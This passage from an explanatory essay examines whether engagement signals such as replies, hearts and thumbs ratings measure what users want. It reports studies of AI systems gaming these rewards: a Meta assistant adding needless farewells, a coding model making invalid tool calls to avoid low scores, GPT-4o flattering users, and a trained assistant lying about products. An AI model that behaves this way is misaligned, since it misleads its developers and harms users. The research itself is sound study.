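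Epstein and colleagues note that they haven't tested this causal explanation, and the evidence on replies is thin. Of the 961 engagement events they recorded from 149 people, 6.8%, or about 65, were replies. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, a news article about the study, overstates the findings when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts, which made up most of the engagement, went to posts that tended to match people's values.

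The party difference has other possible causes. As the paper describes it, the calculation uses one amplification figure for each value. If that figure was the same for everyone, Democrats could score lower simply because they care more about the values that X demoted, even if the algorithm treated both parties alike. Epstein told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that X may also have more right-wing content.

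An earlier audit, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, found that among the accounts left-leaning users followed, Twitter amplified the like-minded ones. For 51 far-left participants, it boosted posts from far-left accounts by about 22%, though the confidence interval runs from 5% to 43%. This doesn't necessarily contradict Epstein and colleagues, because a post by a political ally can still express values that the reader ranks low.

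X has since changed how it handles replies. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said in August 2026 that the company had known angry replies were causing people to see more posts like the ones that angered them. He said X had recently given predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times more weight, and that this had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. He gave no data that outsiders could check.

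A stated value is also a poor guide to whether someone wants a particular post. A person who ranks caring first may still want to read about crime nearby. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people chose which values to promote in their feeds, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking. By that measure, the engagement ranking neither favored nor disfavored posts that matched people's chosen values.

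### Two selves and one session

If people reply on impulse to posts they would rather not see, their behavior mixes two kinds of preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this problem mathematically and compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love chips, or may be hoping the host will take it away. Refilling it could therefore make things worse, which would not be a concern if the bowl held salad.

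In the model, a reflective self decides whether to open the app. Each post is worth v on average to this self while it is interested, and reading a post means giving up W, the value of doing something else. After each post, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. But each post also has a probability p of hooking an impulsive self, who continues to the next post whether or not the reflective self has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness."

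A session therefore has a part that the reflective self wants, followed by a part in which the person keeps scrolling only on impulse. If the person opens the app, the averages are:

posts per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1:

| Feed | q | p | Posts per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
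| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Both changes in the middle rows lengthen sessions from five posts to eight, but one makes the user better off and the other worse off. A company that looks only at session length can't tell them apart. In the last row, a visit would last almost 11 posts and leave the user worse off than not visiting, so the reflective self stops opening the app. The company would see engagement rise steadily and then fall to zero.

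Some moreishness can still be good for users, because posts that are hard to put down are often more enjoyable. Suppose v rises from 2 toward 3 as p rises from 0 toward 1, while q stays at 0.8. The net value to the user is then highest, at 6.5, when p is about 0.55 and sessions last about six posts. Sessions are longest when p is about 0.9, averaging more than 14 posts, but their net value to the user is zero.

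Longer sessions can also mean lower value when users aren't acting on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An assistant that takes ten messages to answer a simple question would also lengthen the session while giving the user less value. Engagement is a good guide to value when little of the content is moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

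Based on the model, a company could find out which kind of feed it has in several ways. It could survey people after sessions of different lengths to see whether they value the longer ones more. It could check whether the number of visitors falls while the remaining visitors stay longer. It could also insert a reminder to take a break. If many people leave at that point, impulse was probably keeping them there.

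Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, gives a reason to expect the harmful kind. Lerman argues that quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and more alike across people than considered judgments, so algorithms that learn to predict behavior will favor the quick reactions. Neither Lerman nor Kleinberg and colleagues measure how much of people's use of a real feed is impulsive. Kleinberg and colleagues' model also assumes that what people prefer on reflection is what they actually want, and it leaves out habits that form over time.

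### Following and returning as evidence

Some behavior is deliberate. People usually think for a moment before they follow an account, and the accounts that X users followed matched their stated values about equally well for both parties. Milli and colleagues point to similar findings that YouTube viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other sites, although many observers had blamed the site's recommendations. Twitter's "see less often" control is another deliberate signal, and researchers have used it to calibrate more ambiguous ones.

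Continued use is also evidence that users benefit from the feed. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people open the app only if they expect to gain from it, so someone who keeps returning must be getting at least as much from it as from doing something else. Even the user in the "harder to put down" row gains 2 per session. This is a reason not to treat heavy users as victims of the feed, but it doesn't show that the feed is the best one available. The same user would gain 8 per session from the feed that stays interesting for longer. The argument also depends on people choosing to visit and judging correctly what a visit will be worth. Someone who opens a link from a friend may end up scrolling without having made that choice.

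People are more likely to follow accounts that appear in their feed, so over the years the algorithm also affects the list of followed accounts that researchers use as a baseline.

Even an angry reply can be deliberate. A nurse who corrects a false claim about vaccines may dislike the post and still be glad to have answered it. An algorithm that learns from the reply would show the nurse more false claims, which they might or might not want. The answer to Milli and colleagues' question would show whether the nurse wanted more such posts, but not whether replying had been worthwhile. A developer would need to ask about both, preferably a few days later, when the nurse has had time to calm down.

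## Heart reactions as a training signal at Meta

A heart under a chatbot's reply is easier to interpret than an angry reply on Twitter, because few people send hearts to things they dislike. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the Meta AI assistant to attract more hearts. Like a thumbs-up, a heart is a judgment that the user volunteers, by pressing and holding a response and choosing the emoji.

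### Hearts and returning users

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They measured satisfaction by retention, counting a new user as retained if they were still active 8 to 14 days after first using the assistant.

| Difference in first-day feedback | Difference in the odds of staying |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points more hearts | 8% higher |
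| 10 percentage points more thumbs-ups | 5% higher |
| 10 percentage points more thumbs-downs | 7% lower |

The odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving. If 40% of users stay, the odds are 0.67. An 8% increase brings the odds to 0.72, so about 42% stay.

Ten percentage points is a very large difference, since users give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. At most, Han and colleagues' training raised that rate from 0.1% to 0.128%. If their analysis counted hearts per message and hearts caused people to stay, that increase would keep about 50 more users per million.

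Hearts may not cause anyone to stay. The analysis allowed for factors such as how many prompts people sent on their first day, but someone looking for a companion may send hearts and come back regardless of what the assistant replies. Because the analysis compared different people, it doesn't show whether changing the replies through training would bring more of them back. Even if hearts did cause people to stay, their return would be only weak evidence that the assistant benefits them.

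### One heart per thousand messages

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the assistant's reply, and a label of 1 if the reply got a heart or 0 if it didn't. A random sample of a million would have contained about 1,000 hearts, so they raised the share of hearts to 10%.

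This makes the predictions too high for real traffic. Suppose the reward model gives 200 training replies a 50% chance of a heart, and 100 of them did get one. The training data has 9 replies without a heart for every reply with one, but real traffic has 999, which is 111 times as many. The 100 replies without hearts therefore stand for 11,100 real ones. The true chance of a heart is 100 in 11,200, or about 0.9%. A developer can correct any prediction in the same way:

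live odds = predicted odds × (0.001 / 0.999) ÷ (0.1 / 0.9)

The correction never changes which of two replies scores higher, so a developer who only wants to pick the better one can skip it.

The ambiguity of a missing heart is much harder to correct for. Han and colleagues describe a label of 0 as negative feedback, but a user who sends no heart may have disliked the reply, found it unremarkable, or never discovered the button.

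Suppose half the replies in friendly chats and half the replies about spreadsheets are good, and people give hearts only to good replies. They give hearts to 1% of the good replies in friendly chats and 0.1% of the good replies about spreadsheets. A random reply in a friendly chat then has a 0.5% chance of getting a heart, which makes it five times as likely to get one as a good reply about spreadsheets. The reward model could predict hearts fairly accurately just by recognizing friendly chats. In Meta's data, hearts did cluster in certain uses, including bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing.

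Users also rarely give hearts to refusals, even correct ones. Filtering out such examples made little difference, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate reward model for safety.

Researchers at Meta tested whether a reward model can learn from single replies instead of pairs. They randomly kept one reply from each pair in a public set of comparisons and labeled it 1 if an annotator had chosen it and 0 otherwise. The reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate than one trained on full pairs. But annotators had judged every reply in that test, so it doesn't show what happens when most labels of 0 come from people who expressed no judgment.

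### A forecast for ten models

Given one new reply with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. It predicted results for whole models even better. Han and colleagues took ten versions of the assistant and averaged the predicted chance of a heart over each version's replies to the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with how much each version changed the rate of heart reactions in live tests. Because there were only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is a strong correlation.

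Meta hadn't trained any of these ten versions directly to get hearts. The result is good evidence that a developer can use the reward model to predict, before release, whether a new version will get fewer hearts, but it doesn't show what happens when a developer trains an assistant to raise the reward model's score. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing accurate replies from inaccurate ones, so Han and colleagues expected it to improve only tone and style.

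### Training for more hearts

The assistant wrote four replies to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the developers trained the assistant to write more replies like it. Reward models for helpfulness and safety picked the best replies to their own sets of prompts in the same way. Han and colleagues trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight given to heart reactions, then tested each on at least a million live prompts.

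| Result | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average predicted chance of a heart, uncorrected | 2.21% | 2.60% | 2.93% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 (confidence interval 0.7% to 18.7%) and by 28% at a weight of 0.3 (19% to 37%). These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many hearts.

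Han and colleagues describe the drops in helpfulness as roughly 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the scores have an arbitrary zero point. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 is a modest loss, since the helpfulness model would give the reply from the version with no weight on hearts about a 56% chance of being preferred.

The assistant became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and its replies stayed about the same length. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. But the assistant also began to say goodbye for no reason, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" When users typed gibberish, the version with a weight of 0.3 said goodbye turn after turn.

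Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way the developer didn't intend, only at a weight of 0.3, but their other results suggest that it began at a lower weight. Compared with the version that put no weight on hearts, the version with a weight of 0.1 said "bye" almost three times as often, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The late-night user might have welcomed a goodbye at eleven, but in one published example the 0.1 version answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

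The farewells probably contributed little to the 28% rise in hearts. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. If that ratio had held, raising their share of messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would have increased hearts by only about 2%. Most of the increase presumably came from the warmer tone.

### From good predictor to bad target

The farewells show how overoptimization happens. Users often give a heart when they end a conversation that went well, and the assistant's last reply is often a farewell. The reward model correctly learns that farewells and hearts are correlated. This helps it predict hearts as long as the assistant says goodbye only when the conversation is ending.

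Training affects when the assistant says goodbye. If one of its four replies contains a needless farewell and the reward model scores that reply highest, training makes farewells more likely in the next four replies.

Even a rare habit can spread quickly this way. Suppose 1% of replies contain a needless farewell, the reward model always ranks a reply with a farewell first among four, and the assistant learns to copy the winners exactly. The chance that at least one of the four replies contains a farewell is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, which becomes the new rate. Over the next three rounds, the rate rises to 15%, 47% and 92%. At Meta, the other rewards and a penalty for moving too far from the original model held "bye" to 2.8%.

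The assistant now says goodbye in situations that were rare in the training data, such as after a greeting. The reward model gives these farewells high scores based on little evidence. But a farewell doesn't make a conversation good, and the user may not have finished.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using a large reward model in place of people, which let them check the "true" score as often as they liked. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimized against them. The scores these smaller models gave kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data.

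*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as what happens when a score correlates with the true goal under existing behavior, but training on the score leads to behavior that serves the goal less well. In a traffic simulator, for example, higher average speed normally meant shorter journeys. Self-driving cars trained to raise average speed blocked the highway's on-ramps, so traffic on the highway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

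Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the true gain, with gains measured in standard deviations:

true gain ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Here r is the correlation between score and true quality across the original model's replies, and χ² measures how far training or selection has moved from those replies. For picking the highest-scoring of n replies, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. If scores follow a bell curve and r is 0.95, the limit works out as follows:

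| Replies to choose from | Average gain in score | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.97 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | None |

The true gain may be larger than the guaranteed minimum, but even a very high correlation guarantees no gain once selection is strong enough. Meta's correlation of 0.95 was between averages for whole models, and the correlation for individual replies could be much lower. If it is 0.5, selecting from four replies guarantees a gain of only 0.1, and selecting from sixteen guarantees none.

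### More hearts, less help

Meta's reward model predicted hearts fairly well even after training. Its average prediction rose by 18% and 33% for the two heart-trained versions, compared with actual increases of 9.7% and 28%, and the gaps between predicted and actual increases could be due to chance. Hearts were a poor measure of what users needed, which was a larger problem than the prediction error. Users gave more hearts to a version that scored lower on helpfulness and sometimes ended conversations for no reason.

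A developer who tracked only the rate of heart reactions would have seen steady improvement. Han and colleagues found the problems because they also measured helpfulness and read the replies. They suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness, but they haven't tested this.

The lower helpfulness scores don't prove that users were worse off. The helpfulness model learned from annotators, and Han and colleagues used hearts because they doubted that annotators represent users. Han and colleagues also don't report which version users preferred on reflection, or whether users of the heart-trained versions were more likely to stay, although the link to retention was a main reason for choosing hearts.

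Collecting more hearts would make the reward model better at predicting hearts, but it wouldn't make hearts a better measure of benefit. Even the gains in prediction may bring improvement only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the greatest possible improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the improvement would require raising that number to the fourth power, such as from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The rule closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a large reward model again took the place of people.

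A model can also learn to exploit missing labels. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company behind the code editor Cursor trains its coding model on users' responses. The company originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid a low score. The company fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

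The coding model also began asking needless questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Meta's assistant, by contrast, had asked fewer questions. What a developer rewards can therefore lead an assistant to ask too many questions or too few.

### Ranking candidates in CharacterFlywheel

Another team at Meta decided against training directly on such signals. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their aim was to increase engagement. They trained models to predict hearts, thumbs-ups, thumbs-downs, written feedback, and whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They give four reasons why such models are unsuitable for direct optimization:

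| Problem | What happens in the data | What the reward model may favor |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Users skip an early clarifying question and rate the final answer | Long answers over useful questions |
| Ratings at the end | Users often give a thumbs-up as they leave, when thanks and flattery are common | Flattery |
| Differing rates | The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation | Certain uses, whatever the quality of the reply |
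| Earlier context | Ratings reflect the mood of the conversation so far | Replies that follow a happy exchange |

Meta's heart experiment shows signs of the first two problems, since the heart-trained versions asked fewer questions and said goodbye more often. Nie and colleagues connect flattery at the end of conversations with the sycophancy in ChatGPT that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update.

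The other two problems matter less when a reward model compares replies to the same message, because the use and the earlier conversation are identical. But a reward model that has learned mainly to recognize romantic role-play would give all the replies similar scores, which would be little help in choosing between them.

Correcting the reward model may not be enough either. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They think the assistant was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, which might also explain why one needless goodbye led to another in the heart experiment.

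Nie and colleagues instead use predictions of user behavior to help rank candidate replies. The system writes several replies to a recent user message, and if the best one scores above a set threshold, it becomes an example for the next version to imitate. The main score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. Of the behavior predictions, only those for thumbs-ups and continued conversation contribute to the ranking, because they gave the most reliable results. Rewarding continued conversation doesn't encourage the assistant to say goodbye early, as rewarding hearts does, but it may encourage it to keep people talking.

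This differs from the heart experiment mainly in degree, since a reward model picked the best of several replies there too. Ranking can also end up making replies worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that a broad class of methods that select the best of many replies inevitably improve results at first and then worsen them. Nie and colleagues expect less trouble because user signals only supplement annotators' judgments, but they don't report a test of the same signals used both ways.

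The twelfth version showed that annotators' judgments can be overoptimized too. On prompts from real users, a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons scored this version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time. In the live test, however, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues then capped this win rate at 65%, with 60% as the ideal.

There is little evidence for that limit. The eleventh and fourteenth versions had win rates of 66.5% and 68.1%, yet engagement per active user rose by 18.2% and 11.2%. The twelfth version won only 43.7% of comparisons on prompts from internal testers, which may have been a better warning, since no other version fell below 49%.

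Nie and colleagues judged each released version by a week of engagement, so these tests can't show whether the ranking gave people more of what they wanted.

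## Thumbs ratings in ChatGPT and Claude

The experiment with hearts did not establish whether people later stand by the replies they approved of, and the same question applies to thumbs ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that it had trained partly on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, although its first users had liked it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained and tested an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, based on factors such as whether an answer is correct, safe or liked by users. For this update, it added a reward based on thumbs ratings from ChatGPT users. It also made other changes, including to how the model used memory and fresher data.

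The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch worried about its tone and style, and some said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, which is excessive flattery of users or agreement with them. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the positive signals from users and launched the new version, a decision it later called wrong.

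The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began moving users back to the earlier version.

OpenAI gave two explanations a few days apart. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, fuller and more cautious, said that each change had looked beneficial by itself but, in OpenAI's early assessment, may have contributed to the problem once combined with the others. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

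Changes that are harmless separately can cause a problem together, as an example with invented scores shows. Suppose the main reward gives a candid reply 3 points and a flattering one 2. If the thumbs reward adds 0.6 to the flattering reply, the candid one still wins by 0.4. The same is true if a different change adds the 0.6 instead. With both changes, the flattering reply scores 3.2 and wins, which a developer who tested each change separately would have missed.

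The user trial was a poor check on the thumbs reward because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If training teaches a model to earn thumbs-ups, a rise in thumbs-ups during the trial shows that the training worked, but not that users are better off. The expert testers' unease was valuable because it didn't depend on users' approval.

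The episode is weaker evidence about whether individuals change their minds. OpenAI doesn't report whether the people who liked the new version in the trial later came to dislike it. The complaints may have come from other people, who would have disliked it from the start.

### What OpenAI said it would change

In its first statement, OpenAI said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. It didn't explain in either statement how it would measure that. In the second, it said it would test for sycophancy before releases, let some volunteers try new versions early, and block a release over bad behavior even when user trials look good. Such tests can catch a flattering model, but they don't give the developer a better signal to train on.

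When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported further changes designed to reduce sycophancy. GPT-5 was still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark that includes open-ended requests for advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared older and newer models' replies to 60 opening messages and found no substantial trend toward more sycophancy.

### Classifying Claude conversations

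Claude also has thumbs buttons, and researchers have examined which conversations get a thumbs-up. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They used about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and a separate set of 563,612 that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025.

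A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations where distortion was very unlikely, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. For moderate or severe ratings, it also checked the text for signs that the distortion had actually happened.

| What may be distorted | How it could happen | A sign that it did |
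|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's theory that the government is plotting against them | "You've opened my eyes" |
| Value judgments | Claude rules on whether the user is a good person | "I resent that I didn't listen to my gut" |
| Actions | Claude writes a message to an ex-partner, and the user sends it | "It wasn't me" |

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that in the December data they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software.

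To check the classifier, one person labeled 50 conversations on seven scales, three for the kinds of distortion and four for related conditions such as the user's vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same level as that person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is easier than it sounds, because on a four-level scale, a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe."

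These levels measure the potential for distortion, which a conversation can have without doing any harm. In a related test with invented conversations, a tired user with a deadline, who hasn't eaten by the afternoon, asks the assistant to "just decide for me." One reply tells the user to stop and eat immediately, and many people would be glad of that reply a week later. The grading model counted it as supporting disempowerment, but not another reply that gave much the same advice and added that the user knew their own situation better.

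### Ratings before and after the harm

Overall, 79.8% of the rated conversations got a thumbs-up. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion did better than that. The pattern changed when the text suggested that a distortion had taken place:

| Kind of distortion | Ratings where it could happen | Ratings where it apparently did |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
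| Value judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The timing of the conversations may explain part of the difference in the first column. Thumbs-ups rose from 75.7% of ratings in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and potentially distorting conversations became more common over the same period. If these conversations were twice as common in the second month, and users rated them exactly like any others, thumbs-ups would still make up 81.0% of their ratings across the two months, compared with 79.7% for all conversations. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every topic area, but they don't describe adjusting for the month.

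The difference between beliefs and actions makes sense if ratings fall only when people find out that something went wrong. Someone who sends an ex-partner a message written by Claude can see from the reply, or from being blocked, that it was a mistake, but someone who comes to believe in a conspiracy gets no such feedback. In a group of about 50 such cases, users acted on their new beliefs by canceling subscriptions, ending relationships or confronting people, and most kept those beliefs afterward.

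This limits what a developer can learn just by waiting. A second rating given a week after the late-night session can take the lost sleep into account. But if the assistant had wrongly convinced the user that a colleague was working against them, they might spend the week noticing apparent evidence of it and give an even higher rating. To get a useful second rating, the developer would have to make sure the user had learned the truth about the colleague. In Gebreegziabher and colleagues' study, a colleague had to correct what ChatGPT had said about a workplace policy.

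### How the researchers inferred regret

The explanation is plausible, but the Claude data can't confirm it, because the signs used to identify distortion can also show whether the user was satisfied. A user who writes "I regretted it instantly" is less likely to press thumbs-up than one who writes "you've opened my eyes." Some of the contrast between actions and beliefs may therefore come from how the researchers defined the categories. Sharma and colleagues attribute the lower ratings for value judgments and actions to the regret that signs of distortion in those categories often include.

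Claude Opus 4.5 inferred regret from the same transcript that the user had rated, and users weren't asked about it directly, so regret counted only if the user returned to that conversation and mentioned it. The count excludes people who regretted a message but told only a friend. It also excludes people who sent a message Claude wrote and were pleased with the result, unless they gave some sign that the message didn't reflect their values. In the December data, the classifier found signs of distorted beliefs in about 720 conversations (0.048%) and of distorted actions in about 270 (0.018%). The researchers consider these figures a likely lower bound.

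The result for value judgments is the least reliable. The researchers could not find a real example of one to test the classifier on, and the classifier detected none in the December data. Many of the conversations it flagged in the rated data may be misclassified.

The people who rate conversations are also unusual. Pressing either button shares the whole conversation with Anthropic, which notes that people are more likely to do it when a conversation was notably good or bad. Users who are embarrassed by what they told Claude may prefer not to share it, so some of the most personal conversations may be missing. A rating also covers the whole conversation, so a thumbs-up may be for a good recipe near the beginning and have nothing to do with the relationship advice that followed.

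Training on ratings doesn't have to reproduce these problems in full. Sharma and colleagues designed 360 artificial conversations to elicit distorting replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They used a reward model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, to pick the best. The share of distorting replies among those picked changed little when the reward model had more replies to choose from. A developer with such a reward model would avoid most of the bias in the raw thumbs data, but would need another method to make distorting replies rarer.

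### Experiments with flattering advice

Experiments can separate the effect of flattery from the traits of the people who ask for it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,405 people in the United States to AI advice that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done in a conflict.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. They read one reply and answered questions as if they were that person. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight turns. The table gives the effect of the flattering advice, compared with the disapproving advice, in points on a 7-point scale:

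| Outcome | First imagined dispute (804 people) | Second imagined dispute (801) | Real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated the advice as high quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The ratings went up while people became less willing to apologize or make amends. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 50% of those who had received flattering advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Many didn't notice the flattery. They often described the flattering models as "objective," "fair" or "honest."

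In the second experiment, all participants read AI-written replies, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written the replies. Participants rated replies lower when they believed an AI had written them, but flattery changed their view of the dispute just as much. A low rating therefore doesn't guarantee that a reply had little influence on the person who rated it.

The experiments compared endorsement only with disapproval, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The differences in the table may therefore come as much from criticism as from flattery. In the experiment on real conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been right.

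Cheng and colleagues also didn't ask people again after they had made up with the other person or failed to. Their results show that people can approve of advice that makes them less willing to repair a relationship, but not whether they would change their minds later. Some might come to resent the advice after hearing the other side and apologizing, while others might lose the friend and still be grateful to the AI for taking their side.

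People may not notice the downsides of a sycophantic AI just by using it for longer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. By the end of the three weeks, people talking to a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions. When people could choose among reply styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

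A thumbs rating would be unlikely to reflect that loss. A user who finds an evening with friends less satisfying than before has little reason to connect this with an earlier chat and rate the chat lower. Ibrahim and colleagues could detect the effect because they asked about people's social lives separately and knew which kind of AI each person had used.

### Rating the advice after seeing the outcome

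If people can't judge advice until they know its consequences, a developer could show them the consequences before they rate it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a shopping assistant. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see what each of three products offers, but the customer has to ask.

Suppose none of the three televisions has 8K. If the assistant falsely says that one does, the customer leaves happy and gives five stars, then gives one star when the television arrives. An honest assistant gets three stars both times. Training therefore rewards the lie if it uses the first rating and honesty if it uses the second. The first rating depends on what the customer expects, which the assistant can change by what it says, even though it can't change the television's resolution.

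Letting real people live with the results of bad advice would be slow, expensive and sometimes unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulated the results. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, decided what to buy and chose which of two conversations it preferred. It made this choice right after the conversations for one version of the assistant, and only after being shown how the purchase had turned out for the other. Each version trained on 10,000 of these comparisons and no human ratings.

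The researchers scored each purchase by its benefit to the customer:

- a product without the required feature scores −1
- buying nothing scores 0
- a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product, divided by the price paid

If the cheapest 8K television costs $800 and the customer buys one for $1,000, the score is 0.8. In the simulations, training on immediate judgments overoptimized for satisfaction, which rose steadily while this score fell.

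Liang and colleagues then tested both assistants on 200 people. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. Those choices gave the regret rate.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments after the outcome |
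|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen no meaningful difference between an assistant that helped its customers and one that left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. On the second rating, the two assistants differed by more than a full point.

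Higher first ratings went with greater benefit among people who used the assistant trained on outcomes, but the researchers found no significant link among people who used the other assistant. How well approval in the moment predicts later judgment can therefore depend on what the developer trained the model to do. As with Meta's hearts, a developer would have to check the link again after training on the ratings.

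Even in this experiment, participants who bought nothing got no new information before their second rating. If one of them had bought nothing because the assistant wrongly said that no television had 8K, that person would have had no reason to lower the score. The developer could fix this by showing everyone the full list of features.

Personal advice has no such list. To simulate what happens after a user confronts a partner, a model has to predict the partner's reaction, possibly from the user's complaints alone. Liang and colleagues' method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer, and they say an imperfect simulation is acceptable as long as this holds. It may not hold if the simulation starts from a chat in which the assistant has already agreed that the partner is manipulative. The simulated partner would then probably behave manipulatively,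 and the advice would look good in hindsight too. A developer could reduce this risk by giving the simulator only what the user wrote before the assistant's first reply, though that would still include the user's one-sided account.

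## Combining behavior and self-report in one reward model

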